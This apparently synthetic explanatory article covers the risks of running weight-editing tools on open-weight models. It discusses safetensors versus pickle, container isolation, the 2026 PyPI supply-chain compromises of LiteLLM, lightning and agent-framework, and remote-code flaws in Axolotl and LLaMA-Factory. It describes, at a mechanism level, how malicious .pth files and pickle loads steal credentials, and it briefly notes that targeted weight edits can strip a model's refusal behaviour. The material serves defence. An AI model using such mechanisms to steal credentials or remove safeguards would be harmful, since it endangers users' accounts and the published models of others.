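# Running untrusted tools that modify model weights: risks, isolation and measurement

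## What weight-editing tools do and what they can reach

An open-weight language model is one whose developer publishes its parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns input text into output. Anyone can download them as files. People who adapt such models seldom write the software themselves. They install a program from a public code repository and run it on the downloaded files. Here, a weight-editing tool is any program that reads a model's weight files and writes changed ones, or that tries many changes and keeps the best. It often runs for hours on the same workstation where its user reads mail, stores passwords and logs in to servers. "Untrusted" means that nobody has shown the tool to be safe to run with the user's full rights, and is not an accusation against its author.

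### What a weight file contains

Qwen3-8B is a typical case. Alibaba's Qwen group publishes it on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models for public download. Five .safetensors files account for nearly all of the repository's 16.4 GB. The rest is a 728-byte configuration file that describes the architecture, an index of which weights are in which file, a licence, a description page and the tokenizer, which is the set of rules for cutting text into the units that the model processes.

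Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Memory Calculator* computes the size of a model's weights in bytes as the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Qwen lists 8.2 billion parameters for the 8B base model, so at 16 bits each, its weights take up 16.4 GB.

A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header, according to Hugging Face's documentation of the format, *Crate safetensors*. The header lists every tensor (a named block of numbers) with its number type, shape, and start and end positions. The rest of the file holds the numbers themselves, without gaps. A program can therefore find one tensor among hundreds and change it without touching the others.

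PyTorch's *Safetensors* page states that loading a file in this format cannot run code, whereas loading a file in pickle, an older Python format, can. This guarantee does not cover the model's quality. According to the format's documentation, nothing checks the tensor values, so a ruined model, such as one with infinities or "not a number" entries, can still load without an error.

### Kinds of tool

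Fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples. The tool measures the model's error on a batch of text, computes how each weight should change to reduce that error, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this many times. It stores extra numbers for every weight it trains, so full fine-tuning needs several times the memory of the weights alone. To save memory, many tools instead train a pair of small matrices for each large weight matrix and add their product to the original weights afterwards, a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

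Merging combines finished models without any training. In the simplest version each new weight is a weighted average of the old ones:

θ_new = (1 − t) · θ_A + t · θ_B

where θ_A and θ_B are the matching weights of the two models and t sets the balance. Another common method, task arithmetic, subtracts a shared base model from each fine-tuned model and adds the differences back in chosen proportions:

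θ_new = θ_base + Σ λ_i · (θ_i − θ_base)

Arcee AI's *mergekit*, a widely used merging toolkit, lists fifteen families of methods. Some discard small or conflicting differences before adding the rest, and one copies whole layers from the input models and stacks them into a new model.

Pruning sets weights to zero or removes entire layers to make the model smaller or faster. Quantising serves the same purpose by storing each weight in fewer bits. Neural Magic's *Meta Llama 3.1 8B FP8* (2024) went from 16 bits to 8, which cut the disk size by about half and lowered the model's average benchmark score from 66.47 to 65.90. The formula above gives only a first estimate for quantised files. For Intel's *Qwen3-8B-int4-AutoRound*, a 4-bit version of Qwen3-8B, it gives 4.1 GB, but the model takes up 6.11 GB. This is probably because the tool left the 1.25 billion embedding parameters, which translate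 between text units and the model's internal numbers, at 16 bits.

Format conversion rewrites a model for different software and often quantises it in the same step. For example, lmstudio-community's *Qwen3-8B-MLX-8bit* is 8.72 GB and uses the layout that Apple's MLX library expects. Targeted editing changes a few matrices to alter one fact or behaviour, and some tools use it to remove a model's refusal behaviour.

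Automatic search runs one of these operations in a loop. An evolutionary merging tool generates a set of merge recipes, builds each merged model, scores it on test questions, keeps the best recipes, recombines and mutates them, and repeats the process. The scoring takes most of the time. Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025), in *MERGE³*, evaluated eight candidates in twelve hours on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory, using 1,000 school mathematics problems per candidate. At that rate, 1,000 candidates would take about 62 days. Their own method tests each candidate on 20 to 100 questions and statistically estimates its performance on the rest, which lets it evaluate 175 candidates in 10 to 21 hours. The resulting models scored between 0.34 and 0.42, against 0.49 for a model from the full 1,000-candidate search. *Model Merging* (2026) likewise puts the reduced search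 at roughly a day on the same card, so even this shorter search runs overnight with nobody watching.

### What a program inherits from its user

On Linux, every running program, or process, belongs to a user. The Linux manual page *credentials(7)* explains that a new process inherits copies of its parent's user and group IDs. When the process tries to open a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and enforces permissions) compares those IDs with the file's owner and permissions, regardless of the program's purpose. A merging tool needs only two model folders, but it can open everything that the person who ran it can open, without a security flaw or an administrator password.

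On a research workstation that usually includes:

- access tokens for model hubs, an access token being a secret string that lets whoever holds it act on an account within the token's permissions
- SSH keys, which log in to servers and code-hosting sites
- cloud credentials, with which a stranger can rent machines at the owner's expense or read stored data
- .env files, the plain-text files in which software projects keep service keys and database passwords
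- source code, including unpublished work
- browser sessions, the stored proof that a login has already taken place, which can spare a thief both the password and the second factor
- other models and datasets, some of them private or under a restrictive licence

A passphrase on an SSH key or an encrypted password store makes theft harder, but a program running as the same user can often use a key that the user has already unlocked. The tool can also delete or overwrite the user's files, add a line to a start-up script so that code keeps running after the merge has finished, and open network connections to any address.

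### Isolation in plain terms

Isolation means limits on what a program can read, write, contact or control, enforced from outside the program. The host is the workstation and its operating system, which are outside any isolation.

A container is a group of processes with its own view of files, network and users. A program inside it can access only the folders shared with the container. The container still uses the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel, or in the software that sets up the container, can let code inside act on the host, which is called a container escape. A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor keeps it separate from the host. This separation is stronger than a container's, but giving a virtual machine access to a GPU takes more work.

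Egress is traffic that leaves the machine or container. A network-free container has only a loopback interface, which lets the processes inside communicate only with each other. Those processes can't send stolen data out directly over the network.

How much a container protects the user depends on what the user passes into it. Qwen's Hugging Face page for the base version of the 8B model includes a sample command for serving the model in Docker, a common container program. The command gives the container write access to the host's Hugging Face cache folder and sets a hub token as an environment variable, which any process in the container can read. It also leaves the network on. A hostile package in that container could send the token to an outside server, though it could not browse the user's home directory.

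### How editing a model differs from running one

Software that only runs a model is comparatively easy to confine, because it needs only to read weights and return text. RamaLama, an open-source program for running models locally, confines them by default. According to Red Hat's February 2025 description, it runs the model in a container without administrator rights, gives the container read-only access to the weights, blocks network access, and deletes whatever the container wrote when the session ends. It also drops all Linux capabilities, the separate privileges that make up administrator power in Linux, and prevents processes from gaining new privileges.

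A weight-editing tool cannot work under all of these restrictions. It has to write many gigabytes, and the result must outlast the session. Most kinds also need a GPU. Fine-tuning and search are impractical without one, although mergekit can do plain merging entirely on the processor or with as little as 8 GB of graphics memory. The GPU's driver runs partly inside the host's kernel, so giving a container GPU access exposes more of the host to it. Long runs add to the risk, because twenty unattended hours give hostile code time to act and ordinary bugs many chances to do damage.

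Tools also install and call dependencies, which are packages written by other people. *Mergenetic* (2025), a library for evolutionary merging, takes its merging methods from mergekit, its search algorithms from PyMoo and its scoring from LM-Eval-Harness, a program for testing language models. Each of the three has dependencies of its own. All of this code runs with the same permissions as the command that started it, and the user has probably read none of it.

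Many tools also include an upload function or documentation that directs users to one. In Arcee AI's instructions for mergekit, the user runs the merge, logs in to Hugging Face with an access token that has write permission, and then uploads the output folder. Following these steps leaves the token on the machine where the tool runs, so the next run could use it to alter published models.

Finally, the output reaches other people. Mencattini and colleagues noted in early 2025 that merged models made up around 30 percent of the entries on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, then a popular public ranking. Someone who downloads such a model gets the weights and a description page that mergekit generates automatically, but can't use either to judge the state of the machine that produced them.

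### The threat model

A threat model sets out where harm can come from and what it can damage. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, define one for people who load models made by others. The attacker builds a malicious model file and either shares it on a public hub, disguised as a legitimate model, or sends it directly, for instance by email. The attacker wants to run arbitrary code when the victim loads the file, but has no prior access to the victim's computer and cannot change its settings.

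For weight editing that model is too narrow. It covers only the model file, whereas the tool and its dependencies also bring code onto the machine. It assumes an attacker, whereas a careless bug can destroy a folder just as thoroughly. And it leaves aside damage to the model's own behaviour, which is the whole point of an editing run. The wider version has three sources of code and two causes:

| Source of code | Malice | Honest error |
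|---|---|---|
| The tool | The author, or someone who has taken over the author's account, adds code that copies credentials | A wrong path overwrites the original weights; a bug pairs up the wrong layers |
| Its dependencies | An attacker inserts hostile code into a package that users install from its normal source (a supply-chain compromise) | A new version changes a default or a rounding rule, and the output shifts without warning |
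| The model repository | A pickle file, or Python code shipped with the model, runs commands on loading | The configuration or tokenizer does not match the weights |

Four things need protection: credentials, private data, the host and the integrity of the weights. Stolen credentials can be used to damage servers and published models that the tool never touched. Once private data has been copied, the leak can't be undone. Damage to the host can outlast the run, and a clean reinstallation may be the only reliable fix. Isolation can guard these three and keep the original input files safe. But the tool must have permission to write the output weights, so even a perfect container can't stop it from writing bad values. Only examining the output can show whether the edit was sound.

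Digregorio and colleagues cite earlier work that found 91 malicious models in three months of monitoring Hugging Face. They also cite scans by the security company Protect AI, which by April 2025 had covered 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. That is about one repository in 27 if each of those models has its own. Protect AI's count mixes real attacks with files that merely use a risky feature, so it is a poor estimate of the number of attackers. Neither count includes the tools or their packages.

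### The example: merging two 8-billion-parameter models

One task serves as the example throughout. A researcher wants to average Qwen3-8B-Base, the model as it stood after its initial training on general text, with Qwen3-8B, the version with further training for conversation. Each repository holds 16.4 GB. The workstation has one GPU with 24 GB of memory, and the tool is mergekit. A short configuration file describes the merge:

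```yaml
merge_method: linear
models:
  - model: ./inputs/Qwen3-8B-Base
    parameters:
      weight: 0.5
  - model: ./inputs/Qwen3-8B
    parameters:
      weight: 0.5
dtype: bfloat16
```

The last line sets the number type, which uses two bytes per weight. The command `mergekit-yaml merge.yml ./merged` reads both models and writes a third model of about the same size as each, so the job needs roughly 49 GB of disk. The two inputs total 32.8 GB and would not fit on the GPU together, but mergekit loads tensors as it needs them, so it never has to hold both models at once.

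Even this simple merge involves choosing a tokenizer as well as combining weights. The two repositories have vocabulary files of equal size, but the main tokenizer file is 11.4 MB in one and 7.03 MB in the other. The difference may be only formatting, but someone has to check, because a model with the wrong tokenizer can produce nonsense even when its weights are good.

With both inputs on disk, the merge has to read two folders and the configuration file, write one output folder and use the processor or the GPU. It needs no network connection, access token or anything else from the home directory. A search over merge recipes needs the same things plus a set of test questions. Keeping 175 candidates at 16.4 GB each would take about 2.9 TB, so a search tool on an ordinary workstation has to delete or overwrite model files repeatedly, and a mistake in one path could make it delete files in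 the wrong folder.

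## How compromised packages steal from a workstation

Most of a merging tool's dependencies come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site for Python software. The standard installer, pip, uses it to download the packages that a tool and its dependencies require. In a supply-chain compromise, attackers publish a hostile version of a package there under its usual name. In 2026 attackers did this to several well-known AI packages. Four of those attacks, two of them on the same package, show how such code steals credentials.

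### When a package can run code

A Python package can run code when pip installs it, when a program imports it, and whenever Python starts.

Most packages come as a wheel, a prebuilt archive that pip unpacks into a folder called site-packages without running any of the package's code. Others come as source, and pip has to run the package's own build script to install them. That script can contain any commands, and they run with the rights of the person who typed `pip install`, even if that person never uses the package.

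Import code runs after installation, when a program imports the package. At the line `import lightning`, for example, Python executes that package's main file, so hostile code there runs before the program has called any function. A user who installs the package but never imports it is safe unless another package imports it, which happens often. Attackers used this trigger in May 2026 in version 2.4.6 of Mistral AI's Python package. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, the malware ran only on import.

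Startup code needs neither a build script nor an import. Each time Python starts, it reads any files in site-packages whose names end in .pth. Their ordinary purpose is to list extra folders in which Python should look for packages, but Python executes any line that begins with `import`. A file with this one line would print a message at every start:

```python
import sys; print("this runs whenever Python starts")
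```

Python also tries to import a module named sitecustomize at every start, which lets administrators apply local settings. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* notes that the .pth mechanism is a documented feature. Once the package is installed, its startup code runs whenever someone launches any Python program in the same environment, meaning the same Python installation and set of packages. Such programs include `mergekit-yaml` and pip.

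Many users give each tool its own virtual environment, a separate folder of packages. This limits when malicious startup code runs, because startup code in one environment does not run when Python starts in another. Once the code runs, though, it has all the user's rights and can read the whole home directory.

### LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, March

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program send requests to many companies' language models through one interface. On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two altered versions to PyPI, but the source code on GitHub stayed clean. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran in its automated release process. The developers believe that attackers who had compromised Trivy used it to steal publishing credentials, then uploaded the packages directly to PyPI.

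The two compromised LiteLLM versions had different triggers. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the payload in 1.82.7 ran when a program imported LiteLLM's proxy module, which many users never load. Version 1.82.8 added a file named litellm_init.pth, which ran the payload whenever Python started. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) instead says the malware ran on installation. For 1.82.8 the difference matters little in practice, because Python may start again seconds after the installation.

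The payload encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address that looked like the project's own but did not belong to it. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that researchers at Endor Labs found the payload could also install a background service that kept checking for further programs to run. Uninstalling the package would not necessarily remove that service.

LiteLLM says the compromised packages were online for about 40 minutes, but PyPI reports 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which blocks further downloads. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate because PyPI operates the index. LiteLLM's own notice also treats installations up to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload, as possibly affected.

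PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the two versions, or about 780 a minute. LiteLLM is usually installed 15 to 20 million times a week, or roughly 1,700 times a minute. PyPI concluded from these rates that 40 to 50 percent of installations took the newest version instead of one fixed in advance.

The attackers also tried to delay news of the malware by using a hijacked GitHub account to close the public warning about it, according to *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (Proulx, 2026).

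### lightning 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, April

PyTorch Lightning is a library that runs the training loop in fine-tuning. On 30 April 2026, attackers published versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 of its PyPI package, lightning. The library's developer, Lightning AI, confirmed the compromise in an advisory. OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026) reproduces the advisory with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

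An advisory quoted in SecHub's *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security* says that in version 2.6.3, the line `import lightning` silently downloaded Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, and used it to execute an 11.4 MB script that its author had scrambled to hinder inspection. Because the payload ran on import, a researcher who installed the package was safe until they started a training run.

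The Machine Herald (2026) puts the time until quarantine at 42 minutes, but the figure needs some caution because an AI model writes the site's articles. Borecraft (2026) relays reports that an account in the project's GitHub repository suppressed a warning here too, closing a user's report within a minute and posting a mocking image. This suggests that the attackers also controlled that account.

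Lightning AI told affected users to go back to version 2.6.1, replace every exposed credential and rebuild their systems from a clean state, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-38407 · Pypi · Pytorch-Lightning*.

### LiteLLM 1.107.0, October

LiteLLM's developers tightened their release process after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists signed images, a private repository for releases and a rule that only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, could publish. An attacker released a malicious version through this process seven months later.

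The attack began with a mistake on 27 May 2026, when the team committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports, from the project's own analysis, that the team noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* describes the later steps from the same analysis. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the system and extracted a GitHub token that belonged to the organisation's owner. That token gave control of all the project's repositories, and the attacker used it to steal similar tokens from two engineers. In the week of the release the team had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release.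 The attacker triggered one with the first engineer's token and approved it with the second's.

The malicious release looked genuine because, in LiteLLM's words, the project's pipeline "built, signed and published" it as version 1.107.0. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), PyPI offered it on 21 October from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. Wiz, a cloud security company, put the downloads from PyPI at about 49,000. The project's Docker images carried the same malware until 14:20. In the March attack, the official Docker image was unaffected because it used fixed versions of its dependencies.

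The package used both startup mechanisms, a file named cook.pth and a sitecustomize.py, so the malware ran even in programs unrelated to LiteLLM. According to IT-Administrator, the developers told affected users to delete these files before running pip, because every Python start would launch the malware again. The developers' March notice had suggested checking with `pip show litellm`, which could itself have triggered the startup code in 1.82.8.

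The malware encrypted the data and sent it to an address on litellm.dev, another domain that imitated a project's own. A second component kept checking a file on GitHub for the location of more code to download and run. Researchers at Socket, a company that monitors software packages, found the file empty on 21 October, but the attacker could have added a location at any time.

### agent-framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, November

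Microsoft's agent-framework is a toolkit for building AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by calling other software. On 17 November 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of the official package, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework*, which draws on analyses by three security companies. Both ran their malicious code through a .pth file. The attacker uploaded 1.26.2 after PyPI had quarantined 1.26.1, so the quarantine had not ended the attacker's access. None of the three companies could explain how the attacker got that access.

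Users were unlikely to notice the theft because both versions still installed the genuine core package, so the framework worked as usual while the stealer ran in the background. The stealer compressed the stolen data and sent it in a single request to webhook.site, a public service that developers use to receive test messages. A filter that blocks only known hostile addresses might well let this request through.

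### What the payloads collected

The table combines lists from LiteLLM and ITPro for March, SecHub for April, and Help Net Security for October and November. A dash marks an item missing from these lists, though the payload may still have taken it.

| Target | LiteLLM, March | lightning, April | LiteLLM, October | agent-framework, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud credentials | yes | yes | yes | yes |
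| .env files | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Environment variables | yes | – | – | yes |
| SSH keys | yes | – | yes | – |
| Git or GitHub credentials | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Saved browser logins | – | yes | yes | – |
| Docker credentials | – | – | yes | yes |
| Kubernetes credentials (for managing server clusters) | yes | – | yes | – |
| Login files of AI coding assistants | – | – | yes | – |
| Hugging Face credential files | – | – | – | yes |
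| Cryptocurrency wallets | yes | – | – | – |

The October payload also took browser cookies, browsing history, terminal command history and GPG keys, which people use to sign or encrypt files. It tried to read the database where a LiteLLM server stores its users' keys for commercial models. The November payload copied existing access tokens and requested new ones from Microsoft's Azure cloud, although nobody has confirmed that Azure issued any.

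For someone who edits models, the Hugging Face files matter most because they normally hold the write token left over from an upload. A thief could use that token to replace the user's published models.

The November payload also read the environment variables of up to 300 other running processes. On Linux, a program can normally do this for any process that belongs to the same user. If a researcher sets a token in one terminal window for an upload, packages running in another window can therefore read it.

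### Which of these packages a weight-editing tool installs

Of LiteLLM, lightning and agent-framework, only lightning is normally used for weight editing. A fine-tuning tool built on lightning imports it at the start of a run, and that import was enough to trigger the April payload. The example merge does not need lightning because it does no training.

People may have installed LiteLLM unknowingly through other software, including agent frameworks and other tools that coordinate language models, according to its March notice. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* also includes among those affected anyone who received LiteLLM on 24 March as an unpinned dependency of another package. A search tool might also install it so that a commercial model can grade the candidates' answers. A plain merge between two local folders doesn't need LiteLLM or any of these tools.

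A weight-editing tool has no evident reason to install agent-framework, so that case shows only the method of attack. None of the three packages in the four cases merges or quantises models, so for those tasks too the cases show only the method. The same method would work in a quantising package, because Python executes a .pth file the same way whichever package installed it.

An unrelated package can also steal the credentials that a weight-editing project depends on. If the researcher tries out agent-framework on the same workstation, its payload can copy the Hugging Face token even though mergekit is clean, so confining mergekit alone would not prevent the theft.

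### Downloads and victims

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people had something stolen. An automated build server may download the same package again for every job, so one organisation can account for hundreds of downloads. Other copies end up on machines that never start Python again or that hold nothing worth stealing. The count can also be too low, because one download can be included in a shared disk image that runs on many computers.

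There is evidence of theft in March besides the 119,000 downloads. Help Net Security reports that the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. A domain's presence in the archive shows that the thieves held data connected with that company, not that they entered its systems. 24 Канал's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* also cites a figure of 434,000 automated build pipelines. It says the theft started with the compromise of Trivy, so it is unclear how much of the stolen data came through LiteLLM's packages. The independent researcher Kevin Beaumont found that some of the stolen keys still worked almost five months later.

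In October, Wiz saw attackers testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials about four and a half hours after the theft, to find out which AI models the accounts could run at their owners' expense. In a small number of cases, they then listed the accounts' users and access keys. Martin estimated that tens of thousands of users were affected but noted that no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October. So some of the 49,000 downloads led to theft, but the number is unknown. The credentials Wiz saw in use came from build servers and server clusters. The evidence for workstations is indirect, though a stealer that copies saved browser logins is clearly meant for personal computers too.

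The agent-framework package has about 270 downloads an hour in a normal month, or 192,534 for the month, across all versions. That rate suggests how quickly a bad version could spread, but the monthly figure is not a count of downloads of the two malicious versions.

### Whether a good reputation is enough

Some users see no need to isolate a package with millions of downloads and a known company behind it, and this view has some merit. People notice quickly when a popular package is compromised, and PyPI received 13 reports about the attack on LiteLLM in March. The developers then checked 20 earlier PyPI releases against the source code and found all of them clean.

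The chance of installing a malicious release is also small. Malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for a total of 256 minutes in 2026 (152 in March, by PyPI's count, and 104 in October), so someone who installed the newest version at one random moment that year had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting one. The chance would be lower for most packages, as few are attacked twice in a year. But someone who rebuilt the environment every week with the newest versions would have faced a chance of about 1 in 40 from LiteLLM alone, and a typical tool has dozens of dependencies. Pinning versions and waiting a few days before installing new ones would cut this risk considerably.

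The argument fails because a reputation reflects how the maintainers have behaved, and in these cases outsiders published the malware under the maintainers' names. Careful checking by the user would not have helped much either, because the source code on GitHub was clean in both March and October, and the October release came out of the project's own signing process.

Popularity also attracts this kind of attack, because a hijacked package already has users. Most malware on PyPI instead consists of new packages that pose as something useful, and the attacker has to hope that somebody installs them. According to PyPI, one theft can lead to another, because a stealer that reaches a developer's machine may find the credentials to publish another package. LiteLLM's March compromise apparently began this way, with credentials stolen through a security scanner.

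The merge needs none of the workstation's credentials, so even a small chance of losing them all is hard to justify. The cases also show that isolating only the merge would be too late, because a compromised package can run code before any weights change. If a researcher runs `pip install` on the host, any build script runs with the user's full rights during installation, and code in any .pth file it installed runs with the same rights the next time Python starts in that environment.

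## How model files and tool flaws run code

Opening a model can run a stranger's code even when the tool and its packages are clean. The code may be in the weight file, if that file uses the pickle format, or in Python files stored with the weights in the repository. Safe settings exist for both cases, but several weight-editing tools have left them off or overridden them.

### What happens when Python loads a pickle

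Python programs use pickle to save an object, such as a trained model, and rebuild it later. A pickle file is a list of instructions, which a small interpreter inside Python carries out in order. Most of the instructions create plain values such as numbers, text and lists, but the dangerous ones import a Python class or function by name and call it (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025, *PICKLEBALL*).

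Honest files need these instructions too. PyTorch usually stores a model's weights in an ordered dictionary, and the start of such a file looks roughly like this in readable form:

```
GLOBAL       collections OrderedDict
EMPTY_TUPLE
REDUCE
```

The `GLOBAL` line imports the class `OrderedDict`, `EMPTY_TUPLE` supplies an empty tuple of arguments, and `REDUCE` calls the class with those arguments to create an empty dictionary. Later instructions fill the dictionary with tensors.

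Ordinary pickle loading does not check whether an imported function has anything to do with models, so a malicious file can use the same instructions to import a function that runs operating-system commands and call it with a command the attacker chose. The command runs during loading, with all the user's permissions. Loading can then finish normally and return a working model, so the user may notice nothing. Checking that the loaded object holds the right tensors does not prevent the attack, because the command has already run.

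Kellas and colleagues cite several discoveries of malicious model files on Hugging Face. Some collected details about the victim's computer, some stole credentials, and some opened a remote command line for the attacker.

A PyTorch checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights, is often a ZIP archive with a pickle inside. Its name usually ends in .bin, .pt or .pth. (The last of these has nothing to do with the .pth startup files in site-packages.)

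Pickle is becoming less common in new models. Kellas and colleagues found it in 44.9 percent of the Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, or 9.3 percent. The two studies identified pickle files differently, so the size of the drop is approximate, but older models clearly account for much of the remaining use. Many repositories also keep a pickle copy next to the safetensors version, and a tool that opens the pickle copy exposes its user to an avoidable risk.

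### Restricted loading

PyTorch's weights-only loader runs the same pickle instructions but checks each import against an allowlist, a fixed list of permitted classes and functions. The list includes `OrderedDict` and the functions that rebuild tensors. If a file refers to anything else, loading stops with an error before the import. A program uses this loader by calling `torch.load(path, weights_only=True)`.

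The loader arrived in PyTorch 1.13 and became the default in 2.6. In older versions, a program that calls `torch.load` without the setting gets the unrestricted loader. Old versions are risky even with the setting on. CVE-2025-32434 let a crafted file run code in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier despite `weights_only=True`. (A CVE number identifies an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.)

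The restriction also blocks harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4 percent) contained a model that the loader would reject. Users can add functions to the allowlist, but they have to judge whether each one is safe. Some libraries switch the protection off instead. The loading function of flair, a text-analysis library, does this because flair's models need functions that are not on the list.

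PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, is designed to load more models while still restricting which classes and functions they can use. It analyses the source code of the library that produced a model, works out which classes and functions a benign model from that library needs, and permits only those during loading. In the researchers' tests on 252 benign and 84 malicious models, it loaded 79.8 percent of the benign ones, blocked all the malicious ones, and added about 2.6 percent to the running time. PyTorch's loader accepted 22 percent fewer benign models. Qin and colleagues note that 36 of the 51 benign models that PickleBall rejected were YOLO image-recognition models.

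An attacker can still try to combine permitted functions into something harmful, but that is much harder than calling any function at will. PickleBall also depends on the library's code being trustworthy, because it derives the list of permitted functions from that code.

### What safetensors leaves out

A safetensors file contains no instructions to import or call anything, and it leaves out the model's architecture, the program that determines what to do with the tensors. A loader needs only a few simple operations to read the file, which gives an attacker little to misuse. Kellas and colleagues cite independent security audits that support the format.

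Leaving the architecture out of a model file matters as much for security as storing plain data. Digregorio and colleagues examined thirteen documented ways of saving and loading models in five frameworks (Keras, TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost). Six of the thirteen can run arbitrary code by design. The researchers then tested methods that are presented as secure and restore a complete model from one file, and found six previously unknown flaws that each let a file run arbitrary code.

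Some of these flaws were in Keras's "safe mode", which describes the architecture in JSON, a plain-text data format. A loader that builds program objects from a JSON description can run code even though the JSON itself contains none. Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed practitioners and found that names like "safe mode" and similar claims made users more confident in the settings than the evidence justified.

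### Remote model code

Since a safetensors file contains no architecture, the loading program has to get it elsewhere. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, includes Python code for the common architectures, and a model's configuration file specifies which one to use. If an architecture is too new or unusual for the library, the model's developer can put Python files in the repository and refer to them in the configuration. Transformers imports these files, known as remote model code, only if the calling program sets `trust_remote_code=True`.

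A safe weight format does not protect against this, because a repository can hold harmless safetensors files alongside a Python file that copies SSH keys. That code may run even if the tool never loads the weights, because the setting also applies when a program loads only the tokenizer or the configuration.

Downloading the repository in advance does not by itself make it safer. VulnCheck's *LLaMA-Factory 0.9.5 Remote Code Execution via WebUI Model Path* (2026) notes that Transformers can run code from "a remote or local model repository". "Remote" in this setting refers to where the code came from, so a copy on the user's disk is just as dangerous.

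Some models cannot run without their own code, and a user who needs such a model can read its Python files before allowing them to run. Qwen3-8B has no Python files in its repository, and Transformers supports its architecture, so the example merge does not need remote code.

### Flaws in fine-tuning and conversion tools

A user can choose safetensors, leave remote code off and still be exposed, because the tool decides which settings reach the loading library. OSV's *CVE-2026-86169* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind in Axolotl, a fine-tuning tool. Axolotl's remote-code setting defaulted to `None`, which in Python means that no value has been set, and this bypassed the check that should have blocked repository code. A check that stops only on `False`, for instance, lets `None` through. Axolotl's code for multipack, which packs several short training examples into one sequence, then loaded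 the model with `trust_remote_code=True` hard-coded.

The flaw came from assuming that an unset value would count as a refusal. To exploit it, an attacker had to publish a malicious model repository and get someone to choose it as the base model for training. The attacker didn't need an account on the victim's machine, and the victim didn't have to enable remote code. VulnCheck's *Axolotl through 0.18.0 Remote Code Execution via Multipack Patching* credits Gregory Tan with the discovery.

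LLaMA-Factory, another fine-tuning tool, gave users no choice about whether to run a model's code. According to VulnCheck's record for CVE-2026-58116, its browser interface passes whatever model path the user enters to Transformers with `trust_remote_code=True` hard-coded. Anyone who can reach the interface can therefore run code on the machine by entering the path of a malicious model, and the record's severity rating assumes no login. LLaMA-Factory's Docker instructions publish ports 7860 and 8000, and Docker by default accepts connections to published ports from other machines. A researcher working alone is also at risk if they enter the name of a malicious repository.

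CVE-2025-53002 is a flaw in how LLaMA-Factory loads value_head.bin, an extra file it uses for reward modelling (training a model to score answers). OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1576* (2026) traces the flaw to a `torch.load` call without `weights_only=True`. The code was safe only if the user had a recent PyTorch, because version 2.6 restricts such loads by default but LLaMA-Factory accepted any version from 2.0. An attacker with access to the browser interface could enter the path of a malicious checkpoint, and a user could do the same unknowingly. Storing the main model in safetensors would not have helped, because value_head.bin is a separate file. In October 2026, LLaMA-Factory still listed PyTorch 2.0.0 as its minimum version, although it recommended 2.6.0.

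CVE-2025-46567 is a flaw in llamafy_baichuan2.py, a script that converts Baichuan 2 models to the Llama layout. NVD's *CVE-2025-46567 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes an unsafe `torch.load` on the .bin files in the input folder. The script treated the files as safe because the user had chosen the folder. GCVE's *GHSA-F2F7-GJ54-6VPV* (2025) notes that the attacker doesn't need a login, but a user has to download or clone a folder that contains a crafted file. The attack can work without a network connection once the folder is on the machine.

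The public records give the following fix status:

| Flaw | Affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Axolotl, CVE-2026-86169 | up to 0.18.0 | 0.19.0 |
| LLaMA-Factory, CVE-2026-58116 | up to 0.9.5 | no reliable fixed version in the records, last updated in mid-July 2026 |
| LLaMA-Factory, CVE-2025-53002 | up to 0.9.3 | 0.9.4 |
| LLaMA-Factory, CVE-2025-46567 | "prior to version 1.0.0" | patched, but the version number is doubtful |

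Records for CVE-2026-58116 conflict on whether version 0.9.5 fixes the flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-58116* (2026) lists 0.9.5 as both the last affected version and the fixed one, while VulnCheck lists it as affected and names no fixed release. It is safer to treat 0.9.5 as vulnerable. That version came out on 30 May 2026, four weeks before the flaw became public.

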